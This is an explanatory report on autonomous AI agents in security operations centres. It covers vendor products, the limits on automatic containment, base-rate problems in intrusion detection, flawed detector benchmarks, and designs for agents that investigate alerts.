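# Autonomous security agents: early detection, automatic containment and coordination between security operations centres

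## What a security operations centre does and how its AI assistants became agents

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for attacks and responds to those it finds, together with its tools. Banks, ministries and large companies usually run their own, often day and night, while smaller organisations tend to hire a provider. SOCs adopted automation early because they have a lot of repetitive work. For most of their history, that automation followed instructions that people had written in advance. Since about 2025, vendors have also sold security agents, which are AI systems that start work by themselves, choose their own steps and use tools. Some have the authority to cut off a device or lock an account.

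How much such an agent can safely do depends on which steps it handles in a fairly ordinary process, most of which is older than the agents. A case involving one stolen password goes through nearly every step.

### One stolen password

Suppose an employee in an accounts department receives an email about an unpaid invoice, follows the link and types their work password into a copy of the company's sign-in page. Twenty minutes later, somebody in another country signs in with that password.

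The company's identity service records the time, network address and device type of that sign-in. A little later, the mail service records a new inbox rule that moves any message containing the word "invoice" into a folder nobody opens. Such records are called telemetry, and the SOC receives them from devices, accounts, networks and cloud services. On the employee's laptop, endpoint detection and response (EDR) software logs what the device does and can also block a program or isolate the machine. Extended detection and response (XDR) combines EDR with identity, email and cloud data. A security information and event management system (SIEM) collects logs from a wider range of sources, such as firewalls or a payroll application, and lets analysts search across all of them. XDR and SIEM products are merging. In *Ignite 2026* (2026), a November announcement, Microsoft widened a preview that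 puts a full SIEM inside Defender, its XDR product.

A tool raises an alert when it classifies the sign-in or the inbox rule as suspicious. Neither event proves an attack, since people also travel and tidy their mailboxes. One of Defender's alerts for this situation reflects that uncertainty in its name, "Possible BEC-related inbox rule" (BEC is business email compromise, fraud run from a real mailbox). The tool groups related alerts into an incident so that an analyst sees the odd sign-in and the odd rule together.

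The next step is triage, in which the team decides whether the alert is real and how urgent it is. Many alerts never reach this step. Microsoft's 2026 white paper *The Agentic SOC* reports that security teams leave 42% of alerts uninvestigated. This figure warrants some caution because Microsoft did the research and also sells products meant to address the problem.

If the alert looks real, the analyst investigates whether the intruder read or sent any mail, whether the same foreign address tried other accounts, and whether the original email carried an attachment as well as a link. The analyst can run a suspicious attachment in a sandbox, a closed test environment, to see what it does. Security people also use "sandboxing" to mean confining a live device or workload, which somebody may be using, so that it can reach very little.

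Containment means stopping the intrusion from spreading. Here the SOC locks the account, ends its open sessions (a new password alone may leave the intruder signed in) and perhaps isolates the laptop. It may have little time to prevent lateral movement, the intruder's spread from the first account or device to others. *How AI-leading Security Teams Are Building the Agentic SOC*, from the security company CrowdStrike, puts the average "breakout" time, from first foothold to lateral movement, at 29 minutes for criminal intruders in 2025. The fastest case took 27 seconds, too little time for an analyst to read an alert, check it and lock an account. But locking people out too readily can itself cause an outage, as when a SOC locks out the accounts department on payday because somebody signed in from a hotel.

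In the removal stage, the team removes the inbox rule, any extra phone the intruder registered for approving sign-ins, and any program left behind. In the recovery stage, the employee gets a working account and laptop again, and somebody usually monitors both for a while.

### Several SOCs, one attack

The fake sign-in page probably fooled people at more than one company. Federated SOCs belong to separate organisations or units and share detections or coordinate their responses, while each keeps authority over its own systems. They take three forms, which differ mostly in who could lock the affected account.

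Some federations operate within one government or one company. Each ministry or subsidiary has its own SOC, and a central team sees reports from all of them. The central team may have the authority to order a ministry to act, and sometimes has the technical access to take the action itself.

Others form around a managed provider, a company that watches many clients' systems under contract. Its analysts may see the same fake page reach forty clients in one morning, and the contracts specify which accounts they may lock without calling the client first. CrowdStrike (2026) announced in March that the analysts of its managed service, Falcon Complete, now build and run agents to do part of the work. In September CrowdStrike (2026) added a memory that its agents share "across every agent, investigation, and tenant". A tenant is normally one customer's isolated part of a shared service. If CrowdStrike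 means the word that way, an agent working for one client can use what another agent learned while working for a different client.

In the loosest form of coordination, independent organisations, such as hospitals or rival banks, agree to warn each other. They mainly exchange indicators, which are signs of an attack such as the fake page's address, often in standard formats that software can read. One bank cannot lock an account at another, so it can only send a warning and rely on people or software there to act in time.

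### From playbooks to agents

SOCs used software that acted without supervision before language models existed. Products called security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) automatically run playbooks, which are fixed sequences of response steps written in advance. For the stolen password, a playbook might respond to a high-severity sign-in alert by looking up the address, opening a ticket, disabling the account and messaging the employee's manager. The software can change a live system, but only in the ways the playbook's author allowed.

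A playbook can fail in any situation its author did not foresee. CrowdStrike criticises older tools for "rigid playbooks, brittle edge-case logic", and the criticism is fair, although the company was selling a replacement. For example, a playbook that disables any account signing in from a new country will lock out an employee who has filed a travel request, unless someone wrote a check for such requests.

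Copilots came next. In March 2023, Microsoft announced Security Copilot, a chat assistant that answered analysts' questions. In Axios' *Security teams embrace agentic AI*, from March 2025, Dorothy Li, the Microsoft vice-president in charge of the product, recalled that customers at first used it only for set tasks such as summarising a recent incident. Later versions wrote database queries from plain English and offered one-click responses, including containment. *Security Copilot for SOC* (cristinadagamah, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Defender blog, described these responses as actions that teams "can take immediately", though an analyst still had to open the incident and click.

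In early 2025, security vendors moved towards AI that starts work without waiting for an analyst's request. CrowdStrike added automatic alert triage in February, and in March Microsoft announced 11 agents for Security Copilot, with previews due in April. (Trend Micro had already shipped agents in 2024, according to Axios.) These were task agents, each designed for one kind of job.

Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent, whose documentation is unusually exact, became generally available in November 2025. In March 2026, *Security Copilot in Defender* (cristinadagamah, 2026) announced a preview extending the agent to more than 30 kinds of cloud alert and three kinds of identity alert. Two of the identity alerts concern password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts, and the third is the suspicious inbox rule from the example above. According to Microsoft's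 documentation of May 2026, the agent runs whenever a supported alert appears. It assigns the alert to itself, tags the incident so that analysts can see it is at work, gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. If it judges the alert a false alarm, it marks it as a false positive and closes it, but it leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the threat real.

The permissions match. For an identity alert the agent needs to read security data and manage alerts, and for email it also needs to read messages. None of these permissions lets it lock an account or isolate a device. A customer can also run the agent under an existing user account, but the agent then inherits that account's access, so Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity with minimal permissions. Closing an alert is less disruptive than isolating a server, but it can still do harm. If the agent wrongly dismisses the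 inbox-rule alert, the intruder keeps the mailbox and the incident drops out of the analysts' open work, unless one of them reviews the alerts the agent closed.

By 2026 vendors were selling collections of agents under the name "agentic SOC". In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google was adding three agents in preview alongside its triage and investigation agent, which by Google's count had processed more than 5 million alerts in a year. In September CrowdStrike announced agents that investigate devices, identities, cloud services and networks in parallel and then produce a single explanation of what happened. Microsoft (2026) made a system called Perception generally available in November, four months after first showing it. Its "red" agents look for ways in, its "blue" agents triage and investigate, and its "green" agents fix weaknesses. Microsoft also calls the plans that coordinate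 these agents "playbooks", although a Perception playbook sets an outcome and leaves many of the steps to the software.

| | Who starts the work | Who chooses the steps | Who may change a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playbook | An alert or an analyst | The person who wrote the playbook | The software, within the written steps |
| Copilot, from 2023 | An analyst, by asking | The analyst | The analyst, sometimes with one click |
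| Task agent, from 2025 | A new alert | The agent, within one kind of task | An analyst; the triage agent may close alerts |
| Agentic SOC product, 2026 | An alert or another trigger | Several agents under coordinating software | Agents, as far as the vendor and the customer allow |

Real products don't fit neatly into the table's categories. CrowdStrike, for example, lets customers put a language model inside an otherwise fixed playbook, so a person writes the sequence and the model handles one step. The later kinds did not replace the earlier ones, and a SOC in late 2026 may well run all four.

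### Fixed controls and language models

Much of the automatic containment in use today involves no decisions by a language model. This is not visible in the last column, but it matters a good deal for any argument about autonomous defence.

Microsoft's *The agentic SOC*, a blog post of April 2026, describes two layers. The lower layer consists of deterministic, policy-bound controls that take a set action, "without deliberation or creativity", when the system is confident enough that it is seeing a known pattern of attack. The upper layer consists of agents built on language models, which correlate evidence, investigate and coordinate the response. Microsoft calls the lower layer a prerequisite for the upper. Its reasons are partly about safety and partly about efficiency, since a fixed control acts in seconds and uses neither an analyst's attention nor a model's computing time.

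Microsoft gives the example of a stolen credential. The built-in defences lock the account and isolate the device within seconds, while an agent searches identity, device, email and cloud records for related activity and puts what it finds into a single view. By the time an analyst opens the queue, the intruder no longer has access, and the analyst can consider whether the attack was part of a larger campaign or whether the company should change how people sign in. Microsoft estimates that this sequence often takes hours today and would take minutes with such a system.

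The lower layer is also the more established. Microsoft writes that its automatic attack disruption, which isolates compromised users and devices, has operated at scale "for years" and contains tens of thousands of attacks a month. When a vendor reports that its platform stopped ransomware with no human involved, the fixed controls may have done it, and their good record is not evidence that a language model would make equally good decisions. Fixed controls can also be wrong, and a deterministic control that misclassifies hotel sign-ins will misclassify every one of them.

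The boundary has started to blur. In November 2026 Microsoft released a preview of "vulnerability shielding", which protects systems that are still waiting for a patch. It is switched on by default, and during an active attack it applies controls autonomously. Microsoft describes it as AI-based and says it reasons over threat intelligence and the customer's environment to choose the narrowest protection that will work. Reasoning of this kind is hard to reconcile with a lower layer defined by its lack of deliberation.

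Microsoft also describes three stages of maturity for a SOC. In SOC I, the organisation brings its tools and signals onto one platform and turns on the fixed controls. In SOC II, generative AI and task agents take over repetitive triage and basic investigation under supervision. In SOC III, agents act, for instance by containing compromised identities or isolating devices, while people supervise. In the blog post, organisations move through these stages over time as their trust grows. In the white paper, Microsoft denies that the stages are sequential and calls waiting to perfect one before starting the next "a strategic delay". The blog post's version seems more prudent, at least for the step from SOC II to SOC III, after which a wrong verdict can disconnect people.

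### The 75% figure

Microsoft's evidence that the upper layer works is a 75% figure that it has worded in three ways. *Charting the Future of SOC* (Liu, Bharadwaja and Kumar, 2025), written by three Microsoft employees who work on the company's managed service, Defender Experts, reported in November 2025 that agents were "running on" 75% of the phishing and malware incidents reaching the service's analysts. For each incident, the agents produce a verdict, a justification, queries for checking it and recommended fixes, and people review the results. The white paper, which dates its figure to February 2026, says Microsoft's internal team uses agents to "autonomously investigate 75% of incoming incidents". That sentence does not limit the figure to phishing and malware or mention supervision. The April 2026 blog post says the company's agents "automate 75% of phishing and malware investigations"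 under expert supervision.

These could be separate measurements that happened to give the same number. More likely they are one measurement, in which case the narrowest wording is the most reliable.

Even so, running agents on three quarters of a busy queue is a real deployment, but the figure measures only coverage. It doesn't show how many verdicts were right, how many real attacks the agents dismissed, or how often a reviewer overruled them. Liu and colleagues add that the service resolves incidents nearly 72% faster "while maintaining quality", but give no measure of quality. They presumably have one, because they describe testing the agents on past cases for precision (the share of positive verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of real attacks found), then running them alongside human analysts before any customer saw the output. The three-quarters figure also comes from an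 expert service whose own staff helped build the agents, which is quite different from an ordinary company's SOC. It doesn't measure containment either, although the white paper goes straight on to discuss "moving from manual analysis to automated containment".

### What agents may do unapproved in late 2026

The main vendors' agents are now allowed to start by themselves, search the records and deliver a verdict without human approval. Microsoft said in November that its Triage Agent could work on about 80% of the alerts in a typical Defender queue, which is again a measure of coverage. The vendors differ on agents changing live systems, and they describe this more vaguely.

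Perception's investigation agent recommends a response, such as containing an account or isolating a device, and security teams "approve critical actions". When Microsoft first showed the product in July, Directions on Microsoft (2026), an outlet that follows the company, noted that officials had given no specifics on how the "actuators", the mechanism by which agents act, would function. On its November product page, Microsoft says that actuators let agents contain threats and harden defences, and it promises approval before critical actions, but it does not list which actions count as critical. Under the white paper, agents may add context to alerts unasked but need human approval to isolate an account, and only people may declare a breach. In the case of the stolen password, Microsoft's fixed controls may lock the account within seconds and without asking, while an agent that has read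 far more of the evidence should wait for a person. This is odd but defensible, since anyone can write down in advance when the fixed control will fire.

Google Cloud advertises "Autonomous investigation, containment, and response", but its *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* keeps a human in the loop for the final decision. Both statements seem to reflect a division of work much like Microsoft's. According to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*, agents gather evidence and reason through alerts, while deterministic playbooks keep high-impact actions under analysts' control. The article notes that Google gave neither false-positive rates nor detailed criteria for when containment needs approval.

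CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks let customers choose how much autonomy to give their agents. CrowdStrike's customers set it for each workflow, anywhere from human approval to "fully autonomous execution", though its new investigation agents stage response actions for an analyst to decide on. Palo Alto Networks gives agents the same roles and permissions as analysts and lets customers define when the agents act independently. So a SOC can buy a language model agent and let it lock accounts overnight without an analyst's approval.

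It is much harder to find out how many have done so. CrowdStrike showcases agents that its customers and partners have built, and it may be a clue that none of them locks an account or isolates a device. An insurer's agent writes investigation reports, a consultancy's translates and tests detection rules, a manufacturer's hunts for intruders and drafts repair scripts, and a German municipality's writes rules for suppressing vulnerability findings.

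## Detecting a compromise early

Before an analyst, a fixed control or an agent can lock the account in the accounts department, a detector has to quickly pick out the intruder's sign-in from millions of ordinary records. This is difficult largely because attacks are so rare among a company's daily records that even a very accurate detector can raise more false alarms than true ones.

### How much time defenders have

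Criminal intruders' average breakout time fell to 29 minutes in 2025, which CrowdStrike (2026) describes as 65% faster than the year before. That implies about 48 minutes in 2024. Some intruders don't need to break out. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that telephones employees while posing as IT staff. In one case, the group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. The account already gave access to the company's online applications, so the group didn't need to reach a second machine.

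Incident responders also measure dwell time, which is how long an intruder goes unnoticed. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the median at 14 days for cases handled in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, up from 11 days. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had got themselves hired. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to these two kinds of case, and adds that long-staying intruders often settle in edge devices, such as routers and VPN gateways, that lack standard telemetry. Intruders using one backdoor on such devices stayed for nearly 400 days, far longer than the 90 days for which organisations usually keep logs. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, up from 43% in 2024, and were alerted by outsiders in the rest.

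The figures in minutes and the figures in months are both real, but they come from different samples. CrowdStrike monitors networks that run its software, while companies tend to call Mandiant after something has gone badly wrong, so Mandiant's figures probably over-represent slow discoveries.

Mandiant found that the median time for one criminal group to hand its access to another fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's malware during the initial infection. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* notes that this division of labour appeared in only 9% of the year's investigations. Even so, Kutscher's advice that a SOC should treat a routine malware alert as a possible first stage of something worse seems sound.

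### Early signs and their innocent causes

An intruder who has just arrived usually needs to sign in, find more passwords, learn the layout of the network and avoid the security software. These actions all leave records, but so does people's ordinary work.

| Early sign | What an intruder may be doing | Who else does it |
|---|---|---|
| Odd sign-in | Using a stolen password from a new place or device | Travellers, people with new phones, staff on a VPN |
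| Credential theft | Copying passwords from memory or files, or guessing them in bulk | Diagnostic tools that copy memory, a program retrying an expired password |
| Directory enumeration | Listing accounts, groups and machines to find the administrators | Administrators, inventory software, auditors |
| Tampering with defences | Switching off EDR or logging | Software updates, engineers chasing a fault |

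Intruders choose methods that look ordinary. In the year to June 2026, CrowdStrike's hunters most often saw intruders running commands through built-in scripting tools, checking which user was signed in, and disguising malicious programs as legitimate ones. Administrators also do the first two every day. Monthly attempts at device code phishing rose fifteenfold in six months. In these attacks, the victim types a code supplied by the attacker into the genuine sign-in page and passes the second security check, so the sign-in itself may look fine.

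Security testing causes false alarms too. After a researcher published code for exploiting a Linux flaw in April 2026, about 94% of the related events that CrowdStrike (2026) saw in the first 24 hours came from people testing it. A Belarus-linked group was also using the exploit within the day, so a SOC that dismissed all of these events as testing would have missed the intrusion. Employees' AI agents also add noise, and now trigger 2.5 times as many leads for CrowdStrike's hunters as human activity does.

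Tampering is perhaps the most useful of the four signs, since few employees have any reason to switch off EDR. In April 2026 MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, split its "defense evasion" category into stealth and the impairment of defences. Stealth is harder to detect because it leaves only small oddities in otherwise legitimate activity, whereas a disabled sensor leaves a gap that somebody can notice.

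### The base-rate problem

Axelsson (1999) showed in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* why small anomalies make poor alarms. People judging a test tend to look at its accuracy and forget the base rate, which is how common the condition is.

Suppose a company records 10 million events a day, of which 100 belong to an attack. Its detector catches 90% of hostile events and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless ones. On a typical day it raises 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones (0.01% of 9,999,900 harmless events). Its precision, the share of alerts that are true, is therefore 90 out of 1,090, or about 8%.

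Catching more attacks barely improves precision. Detecting all 100 hostile events would give a precision of 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth of its current value instead would raise it to 47%. To reach 99% precision with 90 true alerts a day, the detector could raise only 0.91 false alerts a day, a false-positive rate of about 1 in 11 million.

Axelsson's example was a small installation with a million audit records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even if a detector flagged all 20 of those records, a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would make a third of its alarms false. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and he expected the person on duty to stop caring about them. He also predicted that the problem would not ease, because faster computers would produce more records without a matching rise in attacks.

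The prediction has held up well. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from one large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. That is far lower than the 8% in the example, and it is a share of alerts, which detectors have already filtered from raw events. CrowdStrike's hunting service analyses 7 trillion events a day, which yield 14 million leads a day but only about 36,000 customer notifications a year. That is roughly one notification for every 140,000 leads, though one notification can cover many leads.

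However, a SOC needs to catch only one of the attack's 100 events to start looking. If a detector caught each event with a probability of just 5%, independently of the others, it would still catch at least one with a probability above 99%. So a SOC can accept a much lower detection rate in return for fewer false alarms. The drawback is that the one event it catches may come late in the attack.

### Combining signals

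Correlation, which combines several weak signs, is the other way out. It is easiest to follow in odds. With 100 hostile events among 10 million, the odds that any one event is hostile start at about 1 to 100,000. Each sign then has a likelihood ratio, the number of times more common it is in attacks than in harmless activity. (The detector above has a ratio of 90% to 0.01%, or 9,000, which is impressive and still insufficient.)

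Suppose an account shows three signs of compromise with likelihood ratios of 100, 50 and 40, none of which would justify waking anybody up on its own. If the signs are independent, the ratios multiply to 200,000, and the odds become 2 to 1 in favour of an attack, a probability of about 67%.

Assuming that the signs are independent can overstate the evidence for an attack. Suppose the signs are a sign-in from a new country, an unfamiliar device and an odd hour. An employee who flies to Singapore with a new phone produces all three, because they share a cause. Among sign-ins from a new country, the second ratio should therefore compare how often attacks and harmless activity involve an unfamiliar device. If we use invented values of 5 instead of 50 for that ratio and 2 instead of 40 for the third, the product of all three is only 1,000. The odds of an attack are then 1 to 100, so its probability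 falls from 67% to about 1%.

Alerts from real detectors can depend heavily on one another. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector called NodLink on a cloud server that criminals had taken over to mine cryptocurrency. Its 39,817 false alerts came from only 321 distinct entities, such as programs that ran repeatedly. Software that treated each repeat as new evidence would soon greatly overestimate the probability of an attack.

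It is better to combine records with different causes, such as a foreign sign-in recorded by the identity service, a password theft detected by EDR and a burst of directory queries. This is a large part of the argument for XDR. The method is still imperfect, since an administrator doing emergency maintenance from a hotel could produce similar records.

### Sequential detection

Evidence also arrives over time, and a SOC has to decide when it has seen enough. Sequential detection handles this with a running score:

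1. Start with a low probability that an intrusion is under way.
2. At each step, raise it slightly, because an intrusion could have begun since the last one.
3. Multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of whatever the sensors have just recorded. A suspicious burst raises the score and a quiet spell lowers it.
4. Act if the score passes a threshold, and otherwise wait for the next step.

Hammar and Stadler (2021) built such a defender in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*. Every 30 seconds, it counts severe alerts, milder warnings and login attempts, then updates its probability of an intrusion. Their model gives an intrusion a 1% chance of starting at each step. If the counts at each step are five times more likely during an intrusion than without one, the probability rises to 5%, 23%, 61% and then 89% over four steps. A 50% threshold would trigger action after 90 seconds, and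 an 80% threshold after two minutes. A 20% threshold would trigger action after one minute, but two consecutive steps of harmless activity with similar counts would also trigger it.

A lower base rate delays detection. A 1% chance of an intrusion starting at each half-minute step amounts to an attack roughly every 50 minutes, which is more realistic in a laboratory than in an accounts department. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the same evidence would take eight steps, or four minutes, to raise the probability of an intrusion above 50%.

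An earlier paper, *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021), proves that some threshold policy is optimal when the defender has a single action. Hammar and Stadler extend the result to several actions in a fixed order, on the condition, roughly, that higher counts are always stronger evidence of an attack. Their defender can revoke users' certificates, then block suspicious addresses, and finally close the gateway to everybody. Each action has a higher threshold than the one before, so the defender needs the most confidence to close the gateway, which also cuts off customers. The thresholds depend on what the operator gains from keeping the service running and loses to an intruder, so somebody still has to judge how much harm a wrong action would do.

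Finding exact thresholds takes too much computation for most realistic networks, so Hammar and Stadler's algorithm learns them in simulation. It shifts the thresholds slightly in two opposite directions, runs an attack with each version and moves towards the one that did better. Hammar and Stadler measured alerts over 21,000 half-minute steps in a replica of a small company network and reported that the method beat leading alternatives there. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) presents a later version and also evaluates its policies in a replica, which it calls a digital twin.

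In the replica, the method also worked less well against more skilled attackers. A clumsy attacker who guessed passwords in bulk produced counts quite unlike those of normal traffic. The two more skilled attackers' counts mostly overlapped with those of normal traffic, so each step provided little information and the score could rise only slowly. All three attackers followed a fixed script, whereas a real intruder who suspects they are being monitored can slow down.

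An older paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, proposes "waiting-time policies" as a similar middle course between acting on every signal, which is wasteful when most are false, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless.

### Four kinds of detector

The running score needs something to feed it, and SOCs have four main choices.

Rules describe known bad behaviour. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) uses one that fires when a single machine attempts more than 25 sign-ins within 10 seconds. The rule is fast, needs little computing power and is easy to explain, but an attacker can easily avoid it by making only 24 attempts every 10 seconds. The researchers chose the numbers to fit the attacks in their own dataset, so the rule's success there is to be expected.

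Anomaly detectors learn what is normal and flag departures from it. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which rules are precise on known attacks but miss new ones entirely, while anomaly detectors can find new attacks but produce more false positives. These false positives occur because new behaviour is not always hostile.

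Graph detectors are mostly anomaly detectors with more context. Some use a provenance graph, which links programs, files and network addresses by what acted on what. If a document starts a script and the script contacts an unfamiliar server, the graph shows these events as one connected pattern. Others map which machines sign in to which. Vallabhaneni and colleagues cite detection rates of 85% to 99% for these, with false positives under 5%, on a Los Alamos National Laboratory dataset of about 1.65 billion events over 58 days. A 5% false-positive rate applied to every event would mean about 1.4 million false alarms a day.

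Language models can read what the other three mostly treat as patterns. In a single example from Xiao and colleagues, a model given the scrambled commands from the cryptocurrency attack decoded them, recognised a known mining script and identified the attacker's server. Vallabhaneni and colleagues argue that such models cannot hold the sign-in graph of even a mid-sized company, with its million or more recurring connections a day, and will guess when the graph exceeds their capacity. This objection is weaker against agents that query the records as needed, but something else usually has to supply the starting point for a query.

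A language model can also write detection rules instead of judging each event itself. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Argos, which monitors events using model-written rules that people can read and check. This seems a sensible use of the technology, since a model that judged every event would have to meet the same 1 in 11 million requirement as any other detector.

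### Benchmark scores and live networks

Graph detectors have recently been evaluated more rigorously than other detectors, and they performed badly. Much of the research relies on recordings, published in 2018 and 2020, of exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Many papers report near-perfect scores on these recordings.

Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, audited nine published detectors. One of them, ThreaTrace, scored a precision of 93.8% on a DARPA recording, but only seven of its 994 alarms fell on items that its own answer key marked as part of the attack, a precision of 0.7%. The scoring method credited it with attack items near an alarm and excluded false alarms near an attack item. Alarms near an attack item are of some use to an analyst, but most readers won't take precision to measure nearness.

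Four of the nine implementations, including ThreaTrace's, also used the correct answers for the test data, which no SOC has in advance, to choose which version of the detector or which threshold to report. When Moon and colleagues removed this advantage from one group of detectors, the detectors' scores fell by 0.16 to 0.33 on a common measure that runs from 0 to 1.

Another of their findings is relevant to the base rate. Many of these detectors set their threshold at the highest score seen in a sample of harmless activity. If the sample has N items and later harmless activity resembles it, a new harmless item will exceed the threshold with probability 1/(N+1). A false positive rate of 1 in 11 million would therefore require a sample of about 11 million harmless items. Shrinking the sample for one detector raised its median number of false positives from 2 to 464, with no change to the detector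 or the test.

*How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compares learned detectors with a simple method that flags any program name or file path not seen during training. Across four DARPA datasets, the simple method matched or beat the selected learned detectors on key measures of alerting. On the dataset with the richest descriptions of programs and files, a more elaborate model did clearly better than the other learned systems. Provenance graphs may therefore be worth the added complexity where the telemetry is good, but most of these benchmarks can't show that.

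Xiao and colleagues went beyond benchmarks and tested five graph detectors on customer data from two commercial security services. The first attack was cryptocurrency mining. In the second, an intruder started stealing information before anyone installed a detector, so the "normal" training data contained the attack.

| Detector | Mining: attack items flagged | Mining: harmless items flagged | Theft: attack items flagged | Theft: harmless items flagged |
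|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | 39% | 51% | 19% | 35% |
| Flash | 0.4% | 4% | 25% | 30% |
| Orthrus | 0.03% | under 0.01% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Kairos | 2% | 52% | 13% | 26% |
| NodLink | 86% | 19% | 95% | 13% |

AUC, a common summary of such results, is the probability that a detector scores a random attack item above a random harmless one, so random guessing gives 50%. The five detectors averaged 61% on the mining attack and 57% on the theft. Without NodLink, the averages drop to 53% and 48%.

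NodLink, which looks for unusual programs and commands, clearly performed best, and its results show the effect of the base rate on real data. It did slightly better on the theft than on the mining case by both measures in the table. But about 41% of its alerts were correct in the mining case and only 0.7% in the theft, where it raised about 1,540 false alerts and 11 true ones. The miner had copied itself so many times that attack items made up more than a tenth of the server's activity, whereas the theft left only about a dozen such items.

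Two attacks are a small sample, and the researchers used a rule-based system to find their test cases, which excludes anything the rules miss. They also kept each detector's default settings, which a customer might tune. But the other tests support the same conclusion. On a computer whose user did new things every day, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless activity with no attack in progress. Training on one computer and testing on another cut the average AUC by 27%, and moving between Windows and Linux cut it by 38%.

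The most likely explanation is that real users behave less predictably than those simulated in the DARPA exercises. In the DARPA data, less than a fifth of the activity was absent from the training data for over 96% of programs. On a real machine, this was true of only about 65% of programs, and for about 20%, all of the activity was new. One false alarm came from a user downloading many images during an online meeting.

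Evidence from working SOCs remains scarce. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a small subset had production or field evidence. Xiao and colleagues got an encouraging result on company data without building a better detector. They grouped similar processes and treated the frequent ones as harmless, which cut NodLink's false-positive rate from about 25% to 10%. An analyst could then examine one process from each group, reducing the work to about a third of the original.

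## Investigating an alert with an AI agent

Detectors leave a SOC with a long queue of mostly false alerts, and analysts judge them less well as the queue grows, a problem known as alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues define it by three quantities: the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious, the share on which nobody reaches a decision, and the fall in analysts' accuracy over a shift. Fatigue begins when any of these exceeds what the SOC can tolerate. Analysts cope by suppressing whole classes of alert, skimming by severity or trusting the tool's severity score, all of which help an intruder who triggers only minor alerts. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) notes that overloaded analysts also tend to quit.

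An AI agent can examine the last alert of the night shift as closely as the first, but it is less clear how good its analysis is.

### One investigation

Suppose the alert concerns the suspicious inbox rule in the accounts department. A careful agent would proceed roughly as follows:

1. It reads the alert, which gives the account, the rule and the time.
2. It lists rival explanations. An intruder may be hiding replies about invoices, the employee may be tidying up, or an IT script may have created the rule.
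3. It works out what records each explanation would leave. An intruder's rule should follow a sign-in from an unfamiliar address, while the employee's own rule should come from the usual laptop.
4. It queries the sign-in, mail and device logs. Each result may weaken one explanation or suggest another query.
5. It returns a verdict with the supporting records and a list of what it could not check, such as whether the employee was travelling.

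The language model accesses the logs through tools, which are programs that run a search and return the result. Its short-term memory holds the case so far, and some agents also have a long-term memory of earlier cases. Many designs add a second agent to critique the first one's work. *CORTEX* (2025) instead uses one agent to analyse the sequence of behaviour, others to collect evidence and another to make the decision.

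*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDA, a system that combines search tools, a memory of the current case and a critic. Its "Strategist" chooses the searches, and ordinary software runs them and writes the results to a ledger that no agent can overwrite. The ledger shows whether each search found records, found nothing or failed to run. Once the Strategist commits to a verdict, an "Adversary" looks for contradictions and gaps. The Adversary sees the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, so it is less likely to repeat the same mistake. A "Judge" then decides the case or orders another round of searches, with a maximum of three rounds in total. The Judge may escalate an alert only on concrete evidence of an attack, and may close one only on evidence of a harmless cause or after a sufficiently complete search.

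In one case, the Strategist found seven successful mail logins to one account within three minutes and reported an attack with 95% confidence, because no person logs in that often. The Adversary replied that all seven came from one internal address with no failed attempts, which is how a mail program behaves when it keeps reconnecting. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

### What the critic contributes

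Tsegai and colleagues compared AIDA with five common ways of organising an agent. All six used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, on the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from attacks. The best of the five missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. AIDA missed 3.1%, and it cost about 11 cents and took about 13 seconds per alert.

The critic accounts for only part of the system's results. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time removing a false alarm, but never recovered an attack that the Strategist had dismissed. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system, 92.6%, while processing less than a fifth as much text. Removing the Adversary made no statistically significant difference, but removing the Judge raised the number of false alarms from one to nine.

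Agents seem to do worse when they review their own work. Self-Refine, one of the five methods, corrected 16 wrong verdicts during its review but made 79 correct ones wrong, usually without retrieving any new record.

The test was also rather easy. Two detection rules for web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A playbook that escalated alerts from those two rules and closed all others would have caught 97.8% of the attacks with no false alarms, beating AIDA on both measures. The agents did not have this information in advance, but AIDA's designers tuned its instructions on 170 other alerts from the same scenario. AIDA's results in a second scenario with more varied attacks are more reassuring, though the sample was small. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms.

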